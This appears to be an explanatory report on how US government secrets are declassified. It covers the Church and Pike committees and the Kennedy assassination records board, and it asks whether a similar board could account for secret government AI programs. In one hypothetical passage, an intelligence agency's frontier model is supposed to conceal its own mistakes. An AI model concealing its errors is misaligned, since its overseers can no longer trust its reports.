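# Declassification boards and a delayed public accounting of secret government AI programs

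## How do government secrets normally become public, and what does a records-review board add?

In the United States, information is classified when an official formally marks it because its release could harm national security. It is declassified when the government officially decides that it no longer needs that protection. A records-review board is an unusual way to force that decision. It is created by statute, has members from outside the agencies, and decides which secret records on one named subject the public may see. The best-known example is the Assassination Records Review Board, which between 1994 and 1998 opened the government's files on the murder of President John F. Kennedy. Governments now also develop and use artificial intelligence in secret, and a similar board might one day let the public learn what officials knew about those systems and what they chose to do. Whether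 such a board is needed depends on how well other processes already make secrets public.

### Who makes a secret

The rules on government secrecy in the United States come mostly from presidential orders. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first in 1940 (Kosar, *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, 2009), and later presidents have rewritten the rules in their own orders. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) is now in force. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which Congress made secret by statute.

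Under the 2009 order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", which is delegated in writing from the president down. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall within one of eight categories, among them military plans, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The expected damage determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or spare anyone embarrassment, or when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it.

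This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the official who applies it is also the one who wants the information kept secret, and that official need only cite a category from the list as the reason on the document.

Few people have the authority to classify information in the first place. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the unit of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, counted 1,661 people with this original authority at 19 agencies in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Most secret documents come from derivative classification, in which anyone with a security clearance who copies or summarizes classified material carries its marking over to the new document. In 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. Lauren Harper's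 *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) explains that these are the last such figures, because ISOO stopped giving government-wide totals when the agencies' data were too poor to use. The system's current size is therefore unknown. When ISOO inspectors checked 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal 2024, they found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them, including wrong dates for when the secrecy should end.

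### The ordinary ways out

Under Obama's order, a classified record of permanent historical value is in principle declassified automatically on December 31 of its twenty-fifth year, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. To keep it classified, an agency's head must identify specific information whose release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected to" cause one of nine listed harms, such as exposing a human source, impairing an intelligence method in use or under development, or impairing the use of state-of-the-art technology in a weapon system. The agency must also give at least a year's notice to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), a committee of senior officials that can refuse the exemption. Exempted information comes up for declassification again at 50 years, and some of it at 75. In August 2026, ISOO (2026) published the current list of exemptions that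 the panel has approved at each of those ages.

President Clinton created this rule in 1995, and later orders pushed back its deadlines and added grounds for exemption. David found in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* that relatively few high-level records had reached the public. These records show who decided what, so a program can release many pages and still leave the important questions unanswered.

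A person who does not want to wait 25 years for a record can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue, and the act then requires the agency to justify withholding the record. However, the act exempts information that is "properly classified", so a judge decides whether the agency followed the president's classification rules, not whether the public's interest in the record outweighs the agency's interest in secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) identifies this exemption as a reason the act may be of little use for declassification. An agency may even refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is itself classified.

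Mandatory declassification review is a separate route that specialists use heavily. A requester identifies a document precisely enough for the agency to find it, and the agency must review it and release whatever no longer meets the classification standard. Obama's order sets no standard of proof for this review. It presumes that information still meeting the classification standard needs continued protection. The agency head has discretion to weigh the public interest in "exceptional cases", but the order gives no right to challenge that decision in court. The order also exempts information originated by the sitting president's White House staff from this review.

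A refused requester can appeal within the agency and then to ISCAP. According to an August 17, 2026 notice from ISOO (2026), a requester may go straight to the panel after a year without a first decision, or after 180 days without an answer to an internal appeal. ISCAP is the closest thing the ordinary system has to a court. Its rulings bind the whole government, and only the president can reverse them. ISOO reports that the panel ruled on 33 documents in fiscal 2024, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part and keeping 7 closed. FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* gives an older tally, in which the panel released more text in 64% of 1,195 documents that agencies had refused to open.

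Presidents can bypass these processes and declassify any executive branch record on their own constitutional authority, without anyone having to prove a case for release. President Biden used this power in 2021 to order a review of records on the attacks of September 11, 2001. The power can also be used with very little process. In July 2026 President Trump said that Pulte, the acting intelligence director, could declassify "whatever" he wanted, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (2026). A former official warned that careless use could expose cyber exploits and get people killed. The 2009 order already lets the director of national intelligence declassify intelligence, but only after consulting the head of the agency it came from. Disclosure by presidential choice is fast, but it lets the president, who has the most to gain from a selective record,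 decide what to release.

The remaining route is a leak, in which one person decides alone to disclose information and doesn't have to prove to anyone that disclosure is justified. Only conscience and the risk of prison restrain the leaker. Under the order, unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify the same or similar information, so officials may be unable to confirm or correct a document that has been widely read. The public also sees only what the leaker happened to have access to.

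### Why the ordinary system is slow

The most quoted figures come from a March 2023 hearing, printed as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* (2023). The committee's chairman, Senator Gary Peters, cited 50 million new classified documents a year, a backlog of hundreds of millions of pages awaiting declassification, and a cost above $18 billion a year. He also cited expert estimates that between 50 and 90% of classified material could safely be public. Overclassification is certainly common, but its true rate is unknown, because this wide range rests on insiders' judgments and no one has tested a random sample of secrets. ISCAP's 64% also suggests that overclassification is common, but it has its own bias. A small group of experienced requesters brings most of the appeals, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History*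 (2024), and they presumably pick cases they expect to win.

Thomas Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for open records, illustrated the delay for the Senate committee with a request for the files on a single meeting. President George W. Bush had met outside experts, none of whom had a clearance, to prepare for his first meeting with Vladimir Putin. The Bush library found 1,600 pages of classified documents, already about 20 years old, and said they would take 12 years to get into the queue at the National Declassification Center, the office that coordinates declassification.

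Appeals are no faster. In fiscal 2024, ISCAP decided 14 appeals, closed 44 more because they were invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones. About 1,200 were waiting. Even with no new appeals, the panel would need about 20 years to clear the backlog if it closed 58 a year, and more than 80 years if it only decided 14 a year. More than half of the waiting cases exist only because an agency missed its deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

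Most of this happens because reviewers go through records page by page and send each record to every other agency whose information appears in it, a step known as referral. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012), agencies that claim an interest in a record review it one after another, in a culture of caution, and are reluctant to share the guidelines they apply. The National Archives holds the old files but, as Harper points out, has no authority to declassify other agencies' records. It therefore refers them back to the agency that wrote them, which may refer parts of them onward again. The State Department may agree to release a document and the CIA may then overrule it.

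Under the 2009 order, an agency loses its claim to secrecy if it fails to answer a referral from the National Declassification Center within a year. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice nonetheless told the Senate committee that multi-agency review had "brought the system to its knees". She also said officials have an incentive to keep too much secret, because they face harsh penalties for failing to protect a secret, while none has ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much.

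The growing volume of records makes all of these problems worse. In fiscal 2016, agencies reviewed 102 million pages and declassified 44 million, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). But the first President Bush left the National Archives 80 gigabytes of records, and President Trump's first term left 250 terabytes, about 3,000 times as much. Meanwhile, by Blanton's account, the Archives' budget stayed flat in real terms.

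Officials are trying to speed up declassification. The State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables by June 2024, and ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) identifies historical information that reviewers need not send to the department. The August 2026 notice lets ISCAP send neglected cases back to agencies with a new deadline and requires agencies to rewrite their guidance to follow the panel's rulings. LLRX reported that agencies had largely ignored those rulings, so the rewriting requirement could matter a good deal if anyone enforces it. But when ISCAP sends back a case because the agency missed its one-year deadline for a first decision, the agency gets another year.

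### What a board adds

Four features define a records-review board, and each answers a weakness in the ordinary system.

A requester normally has to describe a document well enough for an agency to find it, which is hard when nobody outside has heard of the document. A law that sets up a review board for one subject can order every agency to search for everything it holds on that subject, and it takes those files out of the general queue. Because a statute creates the board, a president cannot abolish it by signing a new order. Its members come from outside the agencies and have no past decisions of their own to protect. The board can order release, and an agency that wants secrecy has to argue for it and can lose. The Kennedy law also made agencies prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, though it left the president the final say.

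ISCAP has only the last of these features. It considers whatever appeals it receives, it was created by presidential order, and its members represent the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the Director of National Intelligence, the National Archives and the national security advisor.

A reasonable objection to outside members is that they know less than the agencies about what an adversary could do with a given page. A board can hire cleared staff and hear the agencies' evidence, but it will still sometimes release too much. Agencies sometimes withhold too much, and nobody outside the executive branch currently has the standing power to correct them quickly.

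Advisory boards are easily confused with records-review boards, but they can only make recommendations. The Public Interest Declassification Board, for example, was created by statute and has nine members chosen by the president and congressional leaders, but the president decides what to do with its advice.

An investigating commission finds facts and writes a report, but control of its evidence can pass to others when it closes. Interview transcripts and an intelligence summary that the September 11 commission compiled were still secret more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's stated wishes, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

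Serving politicians run congressional inquiries and choose what to pursue and when to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate's intelligence committee may vote to disclose classified information it holds, and if the president objects in writing within five days, the full Senate decides. But the committee can disclose only what it has obtained, and no rule requires it to review all of an agency's files.

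### What an accounting of a secret AI program would have to contain

A delayed accounting is a public account, published years after the event, of what officials knew and decided, supported by the original records. For AI, it would mainly cover safety decisions, meaning choices to train, test, deploy, restrict or withdraw a system given the known risks.

Suppose an intelligence agency deploys a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to sort intercepted messages. Some weeks earlier, its testers had reported that the model sometimes concealed its own mistakes. An accounting would have to identify who received that report, by name or at least by position, and when. The dates matter because a warning that arrived the day after deployment reflects differently on its recipient than one left unread for a month. The accounting would also have to show what was decided, even if the decision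 was to do nothing, as well as who approved it, on what conditions and over whose objections. It would have to include the evidence those people had at the time: the test report, any dissenting memo and any assurances from the developer. An official history written afterwards could not replace these papers, because its author would already know how things turned out and might work for the agency.

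The public accounting would not have to include everything. It could leave out the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because readers can judge whether officials acted sensibly without them. Anyone who had the weights could run the model.

Under the ordinary rules, a memo about such a decision written in 2026 would be due for declassification on December 31, 2051, if someone had judged it worth keeping permanently. The agency could then claim that the memo revealed an intelligence method still in use, and if the panel agreed, the date could move to 2076. Some related papers might still be released on time. An accounting therefore also has to state what kinds of records are missing or withheld, and why. Otherwise, a reader in 2051 who found no warning in the file could not tell whether nobody had given one or it was still secret.

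## What did the Church Committee make public, and what stayed closed afterwards?

Congress once produced something close to a public accounting of the intelligence agencies' secret activities, while many of the officials involved were still alive. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had broken the law by spying on Americans. A month later the Senate set up a select committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, to investigate the agencies. The Church Committee questioned about 800 witnesses and finished in the spring of 1976.

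### How the committee got its evidence

The committee could issue subpoenas, but in practice it depended on the agencies to hand over their files. Documents posted by the National Security Archive (2025) show how the two sides bargained. Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, wanted to restrict the committee's access to secret papers and warned colleagues that the investigations could hurt the intelligence agencies as badly as Senator Joseph McCarthy had hurt the diplomatic service. William Colby, the CIA's director, suggested making Church sign a secrecy agreement. The CIA eventually opened top-secret files to the committee, which in return let the CIA read its draft report before publication.

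That bargain gave the administration advance warning and a chance to argue, but no veto. The first draft, on plots to assassinate foreign leaders, ran to well over 300 pages. Colby urged President Gerald Ford to stop it. Ford's staff offered him several options, from cooperation to outright opposition, and he ticked the one "that no report be published". In a letter to Church, he called the plots "abhorrent" but said that releasing the report would do "grievous damage to our country". Church replied on November 4, 1975 that people must learn of their government's mistakes to correct them. The committee removed the names of some CIA officers. On November 20 the Senate discussed the report in a closed session and adjourned without voting on it, and the committee published it the same day.

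Ford's prediction is hard to test, because nobody can count the foreign officials who later decided not to trust the United States. In their memo, however, his staff focused on humiliation and lost influence abroad. Today's ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment would do little here, because an official who wants to hide a scandal can usually claim that disclosing it would damage foreign relations.

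### What the reports revealed

The assassination report described CIA schemes to kill Fidel Castro with toxic cigars, exploding seashells and poison pills, some of them in partnership with the Mafia. It also covered plots involving Patrice Lumumba in Congo and General René Schneider in Chile, among others. The investigators had top-secret files and sworn witnesses, and were working five to fifteen years after the events, but they could not fully answer the most important question in an accounting, which is who made the decisions. They could not establish whether any president had ordered the killings. Officials had talked around the subject so that their superiors could later deny knowing, and the committee found the chain of command too ambiguous to say how high the knowledge and approval had gone.

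In a separate report on Chile, the committee described a decade of American covert action against the Socialist leader Salvador Allende. According to the National Security Archive, the committee concluded that only a severe threat to national security could justify such action, and that it was "far from clear" that Chile had posed one.

Other volumes dealt with surveillance at home. Under its COINTELPRO program, the FBI had spied on civil rights and antiwar activists and tried to disrupt their work. The CIA had drugged unwitting people in MKULTRA, its mind-control research. It had also opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973 and used them to build an index of about 1.5 million names. In Project MINARET, the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted the messages of Americans on a watch list. Harper notes that its targets included members of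 the Church Committee. The public learned this only in 2013, when ISCAP, the appeals panel for declassification, released part of an internal NSA history that named Church himself.

The reports changed policy quickly. In February 1976 Ford signed an order forbidding government employees to engage in political assassination, and later presidents kept the ban. Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive credits Church's insistence on publication with effectively ending officially sanctioned murder of foreign leaders for nearly half a century. That seems generous, since the United States killed an Iranian general with a drone in 2020 and called it self-defense. The surveillance findings may have had less effect. For the report's fiftieth anniversary, Barry (2026) interviewed Matthew Guariglia and Brian Hochman, who wrote a book about it. The interview, *Burglaries, Assassinations, and Mind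 Control*, claims that the government still spies on people for their political beliefs, regardless of the law, and can now collect far more data.

### The House report that the House suppressed

The House ran its own inquiry under Otis Pike, a Democrat from New York. In September 1975 Pike's committee published a passage that the CIA wanted kept secret, and Ford cut off its supply of classified documents. To regain access, the committee accepted that the president would make the final decision on releasing what he supplied. Pike later argued that this arrangement did not cover the final report. The House disagreed, and on January 29, 1976 it voted 246 to 124 to withhold the report until the president certified that it contained nothing harmful to intelligence work.

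The timing hurt Pike because gunmen had murdered Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, five weeks earlier. The agency's defenders blamed the climate of disclosure, although neither committee had named him. A copy of the report soon reached the CBS journalist Daniel Schorr, and the Village Voice printed much of it in February. The public could therefore read Pike's findings only in a leaked text that the House had not approved for release.

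The two committees had much the same legal powers. Church had agreed to let the executive branch read his draft, while Pike had given the president a say over publication. By January, Pike had also lost the support of the House.

### A power to overrule the president, and its disuse

In May 1976 the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee, which now also oversees the intelligence agencies' use of AI. According to The Cipher Brief, while senators were drafting Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee, Strom Thurmond and John Stennis asked the CIA for input on their talking points about oversight.

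Section 8 of the resolution nonetheless provides a way to publish a secret against the president's wishes. The committee must first vote that disclosure would serve the public interest. If the information is classified and the executive branch wants it kept secret, the committee consults the Senate's two party leaders and then notifies the president, who has five days to object. Any objection must come from the president personally and explain why the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest. The committee may then refer the dispute to the full Senate. Senators debate it behind closed doors for no more than nine days of session, then vote in the open without describing the secret. As the Congressional Research Service explains, they can release all or part of the information, refuse, or return the matter to the committee for a final decision.

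The Senate appears never to have taken this procedure as far as a vote. Just after the public learned that the NSA was collecting telephone records in bulk, the Anchorage Daily News (2013) found that the provision had gone unused for nearly forty years. Members of the committee had said that secrecy rules prevented them from warning anyone, although section 8 at least let them try. *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), a post on the legal blog Point of Order, likewise found that the full Senate had "apparently never" voted under section 8, and suggested that the elaborate procedure was part of the reason; there is no sign of such a vote since.

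The best opportunity for a section 8 vote came with the committee's own study of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The chairman, Dianne Feinstein, clearly wanted the study published, but Point of Order's *SSCI's Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate's Prerogatives* (2014) criticized her for never asking for the vote. She instead sent the summary to the executive branch for declassification, and the committee released it in December 2014 after months of argument over deletions. The full report, of more than 6,000 pages, stayed secret. When a journalist sued the committee to obtain it, the Senate instructed its lawyers to fight the case (Congressional Record, 2021).

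The House has a similar rule. Its intelligence committee used it in 2018 to release a memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but President Trump favored the release, so the House did not need the rule's procedure for disputes.

The committee's power to vote for disclosure can matter even when unused, because an agency may give way in negotiation if it knows the committee could vote. Nobody outside those negotiations can tell how often that happens. Senators hold back from forcing a vote because they could lose it or be blamed for any harm that follows, and because the committee would still need the agencies' cooperation afterwards.

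### The committee's own files

The Church Committee published its conclusions and some of its evidence, but much of its archive remained closed. Under a rule that the Senate adopted in 1980, most of its records open after 20 years, and investigative files containing personal data about individuals open after 50. The rule's text, in the National Archives' *Senate Resolution 474 (96th Congress)*, lets a committee choose different dates but does not authorize any disclosure that a law or a president's order forbids. A page that is still classified when the Senate's closure period ends therefore stays closed until someone declassifies it.

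Some of the Church Committee's files came out early because they bore on the Kennedy assassination and were therefore covered by the Kennedy records law. The review board created by that law first had to reach an agreement with the Senate's intelligence committee, and the board's general counsel, Gunn (1997), sent that agreement to the National Archives. Several dozen Church Committee records were still among the Kennedy papers released in 2025, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of JFK Releases 2026* (2026).

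The remaining files reached the fifty-year mark in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025, the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) approved a bill that would have told the CIA's director to prepare for and speed up "the required declassification in 2026" of the eligible files. The provision was dropped in negotiations with the House, and the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which absorbed the rest of the intelligence bill, has no section on the Church files. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* tells agencies to follow all the directions in the Senate's earlier report on the bill. But that report only summarizes the dropped provision in a sentence, so the CIA could reasonably deny that it was ever told to act. No general opening of the files appears to have followed by early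 December 2026.

Outsiders also struggle to judge how much remains closed. According to Kennedys and King's *The War on Oliver Stone’s JFK Records Act* (2026), the National Archives offers no complete public index to the Church Committee collection. The site is a partisan source, since it argues that Kennedy died in a conspiracy, but a missing index would still be a serious obstacle.

Other records never reached the committee. In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had ordered the MKULTRA files destroyed, so the committee's staff had to reconstruct the program from fragments. In 1977, a year after the committee closed, a Freedom of Information Act request uncovered thousands of pages of the program's financial records, which had survived in another part of the agency. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna, who leads a House task force on declassification, said that the CIA was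 declassifying newly discovered MKULTRA documents (Cathell, 2026, *CIA declassifying newly discovered MKUltra documents*). The Washington Examiner reported that the affair began when a CIA officer told a Senate committee that someone had taken about 40 boxes of Kennedy and MKULTRA material from the intelligence director's office during a declassification review. That office denied that the CIA had raided it or seized the files. Until the documents are released, the public cannot know whether they add anything to the committee's findings.

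### Later law, in both directions

In 1984 Congress passed the CIA Information Act, which exempts the agency's operational files from search and review under the Freedom of Information Act. These files record how the CIA recruits sources and runs operations. Supporters pointed out that CIA officers had been reviewing them page by page and then withholding nearly everything, which delayed all other requests. Even the American Civil Liberties Union supported the bill, hoping for faster answers to requests for the files that remained open.

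Despite the exemption, people can still request information about themselves and about covert actions that the government has acknowledged. The CIA must also search its operational files for records on the specific subject of an official investigation into illegal or improper intelligence work. An inquiry like Church's can therefore widen what the public may request later, although properly classified passages remain exempt and this exception does not cover misconduct that nobody has investigated. The CIA decides which files count as operational and has to reconsider those choices only once every ten years.

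In 1991, by contrast, Congress required more disclosure about the history of American foreign policy. The State Department has published the official record of American diplomacy, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, since 1861, and it runs to more than 450 volumes, according to The Spokesman-Review. In 1989 the department published a volume on Iran in the early 1950s that omitted the CIA's part in the 1953 coup against Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh. Warren Cohen, the chairman of the department's outside advisory committee, resigned in protest. Congress responded with a statute that requires a "thorough, accurate, and reliable" record of major foreign policy decisions within 30 years of the events. The statute obliges other agencies, including the CIA, to give the department's historians access to their files, and it forbids leaving out facts to conceal a defect of policy.

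The historians have usually missed the 30-year deadline. Their volume on the Iran hostage crisis, which began in November 1979, appeared in November 2020. Several volumes on the Reagan administration were still unpublished in 2025, although all were due by January 2019. The corrected history of the 1953 coup came out in 2017, 64 years after the event. As in the ordinary system, most of the delay comes from waiting for other agencies to clear documents, which can take years after the historians select them. The statute sets a deadline for publication but gives nobody outside the agencies the power to release documents when it passes.

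The law gave the advisory committee a permanent legal basis. The Office of the Historian's *Charter of the Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation* gives the committee nine members, none of them government employees, and six come from lists of nominees from scholarly associations. James Goldgeier, a former member, told an interviewer on Central Florida Public Media (2025) that the committee helped when declassification stalled and advised on whether a volume could still be reliable without a document an agency refused to clear.

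The committee's position was never secure. In 2008 its chairman, William Roger Louis, resigned and warned that mismanagement had put the series in jeopardy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *State Dept*. The American Historical Association described a later dispute in which the State Department refused to renew the terms of three members, although it had routinely approved renewals until then. In late April 2025, President Trump dismissed all nine members, The Foreign Service Journal (2025) reported. The American Historical Association protested that by law the committee "shall" operate permanently, and that it could not carry out its duties without members. PRIA's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025), a summary of an official notice, records that the department canceled the September and December meetings and left the one due in March 2026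 undecided. There has been no public sign of new members since then. The committee still exists in law, but a president can evidently stop its work by leaving the seats empty.

### Inquiries and boards compared

Church's investigators could put officials under oath and ask about conversations that nobody had written down. A records-review board may question people to find files, but its job is to release documents. In the earlier example of an AI model that concealed its mistakes, a committee could ask the testers whom they had called, while a board would learn of the call only if someone had noted it. An inquiry can also assign blame, propose new laws and work quickly. The Church Committee published its assassination report ten months after the Senate created the committee, when a president could still be embarrassed into changing the rules.

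A declassification board has to review all the records it can find on its subject, including those that complicate the story, and it gives readers the originals. The Church Committee chose what to quote in its 285-page report, and readers could not check that choice against the closed files. A board with binding power can also order records released without a majority of legislators willing to defy the president on a particular day, though the Kennedy records law let the president overrule its board.

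## How did the Assassination Records Review Board decide what to release?

The Church Committee's papers were only a small part of what the government still kept secret about President Kennedy's murder. In 1964, a commission led by Chief Justice Earl Warren concluded that Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy and acted alone. In 1979, the House Select Committee on Assassinations agreed that Oswald fired the shots that hit the president, but it thought there had probably been a conspiracy. House rules sealed that committee's unpublished records until 2029. Oliver Stone's film *JFK* (1991) portrayed government agents as the conspirators and ended by telling audiences about the sealed files. The film was right about the files, though the Assassination Records Review Board (1998) called it "largely fictional" in its final report.

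Freedom of Information Act requests had left many of the assassination records closed. The Act does not cover Congress's unpublished records and exempts the CIA's operational files, and some agencies were five years behind in answering requests. By 1992 the CIA had released about 11,000 of an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 pages on the assassination. The FBI had released some 220,000 pages and was withholding or had not processed another 260,000.

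Congress held hearings that spring and summer, and the CIA and FBI promised to cooperate. Only the Justice Department, speaking for the White House, raised serious objections. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on October 26, 1992 (Society of American Archivists, *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992*). In his *Statement on Signing the President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act* (1992), Bush supported the law's goals but reserved a constitutional right to withhold more than it allowed.

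### Five outsiders with legal powers

The U.S. Congress' *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992* (1992) presumed that every government record on the assassination should be open immediately, and it required agencies to prove otherwise. It created a board of five private citizens to judge the agencies' claims. The president nominated them after considering names from the Society of American Archivists, the American Bar Association and two historians' associations, and the Senate confirmed them. Members could not work for the government or have taken part in an official investigation of the murder. At least one had to be a historian and one a lawyer. President Clinton chose Henry Graff, Kermit Hall, William Joyce, Anna Nelson and John Tunheim, who became chairman. Four of the five were trained historians.

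The president could remove board members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, malfeasance or incapacity, and had to explain the removal to Congress within ten days. A dismissed member could sue, and a court could order reinstatement. On paper, this was much stronger protection than the State Department's historical committee had when President Trump dismissed all nine of its members in 2025.

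The board members had other jobs and met once or twice a month, so they depended on their staff. The final report lists 18 staff members, including separate chief analysts for CIA, FBI and military records. Staff needed Top Secret clearances but could not be serving federal employees. The ban on federal employees kept out people with an agency to return to, but it also excluded nearly everyone who already had a clearance, and the board later complained about the time and money it spent on security checks.

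The board could inspect agency files, subpoena witnesses and documents, seek immunity for witnesses, and make an agency explain in writing why it had destroyed a record. Its disclosure orders overrode almost every other law. The main exception was the law that keeps tax returns secret. The Internal Revenue Service had asked Congress to lift that restriction for assassination records, but Congress refused, so Oswald's tax returns stayed closed. Researchers wanted them to resolve discrepancies in what was known about his earnings.

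### What counted as an assassination record

Congress deliberately defined "assassination record" loosely. The definition automatically included the files of the earlier investigations, but Congress expected the search to go further and let the board decide how far. The board held public hearings, published a draft definition for comment, and issued the final rule in June 1995. The rule covered anything "reasonably related" to the assassination or its investigations, including records that did not mention Kennedy's death.

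The board's power to decide which records were relevant settled many later disputes in advance. The FBI had been marking large parts of its files "NAR", for "not assassination related", and setting them aside. The board agreed with most of those judgments, but under its rule only the board could make them, so the FBI dropped the label and let the board's staff see the pages. If the agencies had still decided relevance themselves, they could have withheld a record without showing that its release would do harm.

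The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the president on intelligence, disputed the broad definition. In 1997 the review board's staff found passages in the advisory board's files, many of them about policy toward Cuba. The advisory board's chairman, former senator Warren Rudman, appeared before the review board in August 1998 to argue that the law did not cover these passages. The review board designated them as assassination records anyway, weeks before it closed, and the advisory board reserved its right to appeal.

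The definition also covered papers in private hands. Gary Raymond, a former investigator for the New Orleans district attorney, had kept grand jury transcripts at home. They came from the only prosecution ever brought over Kennedy's murder, the failed case against the businessman Clay Shaw. Raymond sent the transcripts to Washington after the board held a hearing in New Orleans.

### The path of a single record

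The process began with the agency, which had 300 days to search its own files. For each record, it filled in an identification form with a 13-digit number, the date, the author, the subjects and the number of pages. It sent whatever it was willing to open to the National Archives. To keep back even one word, it had to request a postponement, the act's term for withholding something until a later date, and cite one of five grounds:

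- a threat to defense, intelligence or foreign relations from exposing an agent, a method still in use or another current matter;
- a substantial risk of harm to a living person who had given the government information in confidence;
- a serious and unwarranted invasion of privacy;
- a breach of a promise of confidentiality that still needed protection;
- the exposure of current methods for guarding officials.

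An agency that wanted to postpone the release of a passage had to support its claim of harm with clear and convincing evidence. For every ground except the risk to informants, it also had to show that the harm outweighed the public interest in disclosure. An analyst on the board's staff examined the passage and the evidence, then recommended whether to grant the postponement. The members then voted, usually in closed session because the material was secret. A quorum was three members, and a decision required three votes.

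The board had 14 days to notify the agency and publish its decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An agency that objected could ask the board to reconsider or appeal to the president. The president had 30 days to rule, could not delegate the decision, and had to justify it in writing under the same standards that bound the board.

When the board agreed to a postponement, it tried to remove as little as possible and put substitute language in the gap, so a reader might see "CIA Employee" or "surveillance method" instead of a black bar. The board also set a date to release the missing words. It often chose ten years for an informant's name and 2017 for a source whose own government might call him a traitor. The act required everything to be opened in 2017 unless the president certified a continuing harm.

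The substitutes for the names of overseas CIA stations included numbers. "CIA Installation in Western Hemisphere 1" always meant the same place, so researchers could follow one station through thousands of documents without learning which city it was in. Ordinary deletions would have hidden which reports came from the same station.

### The officer called "John Scelso"

The case of one CIA officer shows how the Board weighed a claim for secrecy. He led the CIA's Western Hemisphere 3 division just after the assassination and later testified to the Church Committee and the House assassinations committee under a throwaway alias, "John Scelso". His real name appeared on hundreds of documents, many of them from the CIA's worldwide investigation of the murder. Historians had an obvious reason to want the name, and the Board was at first inclined to release it.

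The act protected an intelligence agent only if his identity "currently requires protection", so the CIA had to show why disclosure would still be dangerous more than 30 years later. It gave the board evidence about the agent's present situation, showed it letters he had written, and arranged for a board staff member to interview him. *The Standards for Review*, the chapter of the board's final report that explains such decisions, calls the CIA's argument convincing.

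The board temporarily replaced the official's real name with "Scelso" wherever it appeared. In May 1996 it decided to release the name in five years or on his death. The final terms set the release for May 1, 2001, or three months after he died, whichever came sooner. Meanwhile, readers could trace what he had written and received throughout the investigation. Knowing that one man had handled all those papers mattered more for judging the CIA's conduct than knowing his name.

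The board reached a careful compromise in this case by putting more effort into one person than it could put into each name in the files.

### How votes became a "common law"

At first the board's members debated every deletion. They had been chosen for their professional skill and knew little about the assassination, so the debates were partly how they learned the subject. The debates also showed the agencies that general arguments would fail. In 1995 the FBI gave the board a briefing and position papers on why it should never expose informants. The staff found that the arguments were essentially those the FBI used in Freedom of Information Act cases. The board rejected them because it wanted evidence about the specific informant in each document.

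The FBI then asked some informants, or their relatives, whether they objected to being named, and all of them did. The board replied that such interviews were unnecessary and not very useful. It wanted to know whether the informant was still alive and whether the file contained evidence of a real danger. The two sides eventually agreed on a one-page form with these questions, which the FBI could answer from records at its headquarters.

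The CIA asked to withhold the names of all its officers until 2017. The board refused and set aside a "name day" in December 1995 for the agency to justify its claims one by one, but the CIA only repeated its blanket request. The members could have released every name that day for lack of evidence. They didn't want to endanger anyone, so they gave the agency more time and held further name days in May 1996 and May 1997, and the CIA gradually provided evidence. The board protected officers who were still active, had retired under cover or abroad, or objected when the CIA contacted them, but it required more proof when the public interest in a name was high.

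Some of the CIA's other claims were weaker. It wanted to hide "ODENVY", an old code word for the FBI that it had already released elsewhere. In one cable, it agreed to release the code words "RYBAT" and "GPFLOOR" separately but not the line where they appeared together. It never explained why, and the board released the line.

The board also refused to accept the "mosaic theory" as sufficient reason for secrecy. According to this theory, the government should withhold even harmless fragments of information because an adversary could combine them into something damaging. The board objected that this reasoning could justify withholding almost anything. It still recognized the risk, and usually withheld the digits that identified a particular informant in FBI reports while releasing the letters that showed which field office he reported to and whether he dealt with criminal or security cases.

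Decisions like these built up into what the board called its "common law", after the law that judges make by deciding cases. The staff marked a claim green if it raised a settled question, yellow if they were unsure of the board's view, and red if the question was new or especially important. As the rules became familiar, most of the records at meetings came to be green, and the members approved them in large batches.

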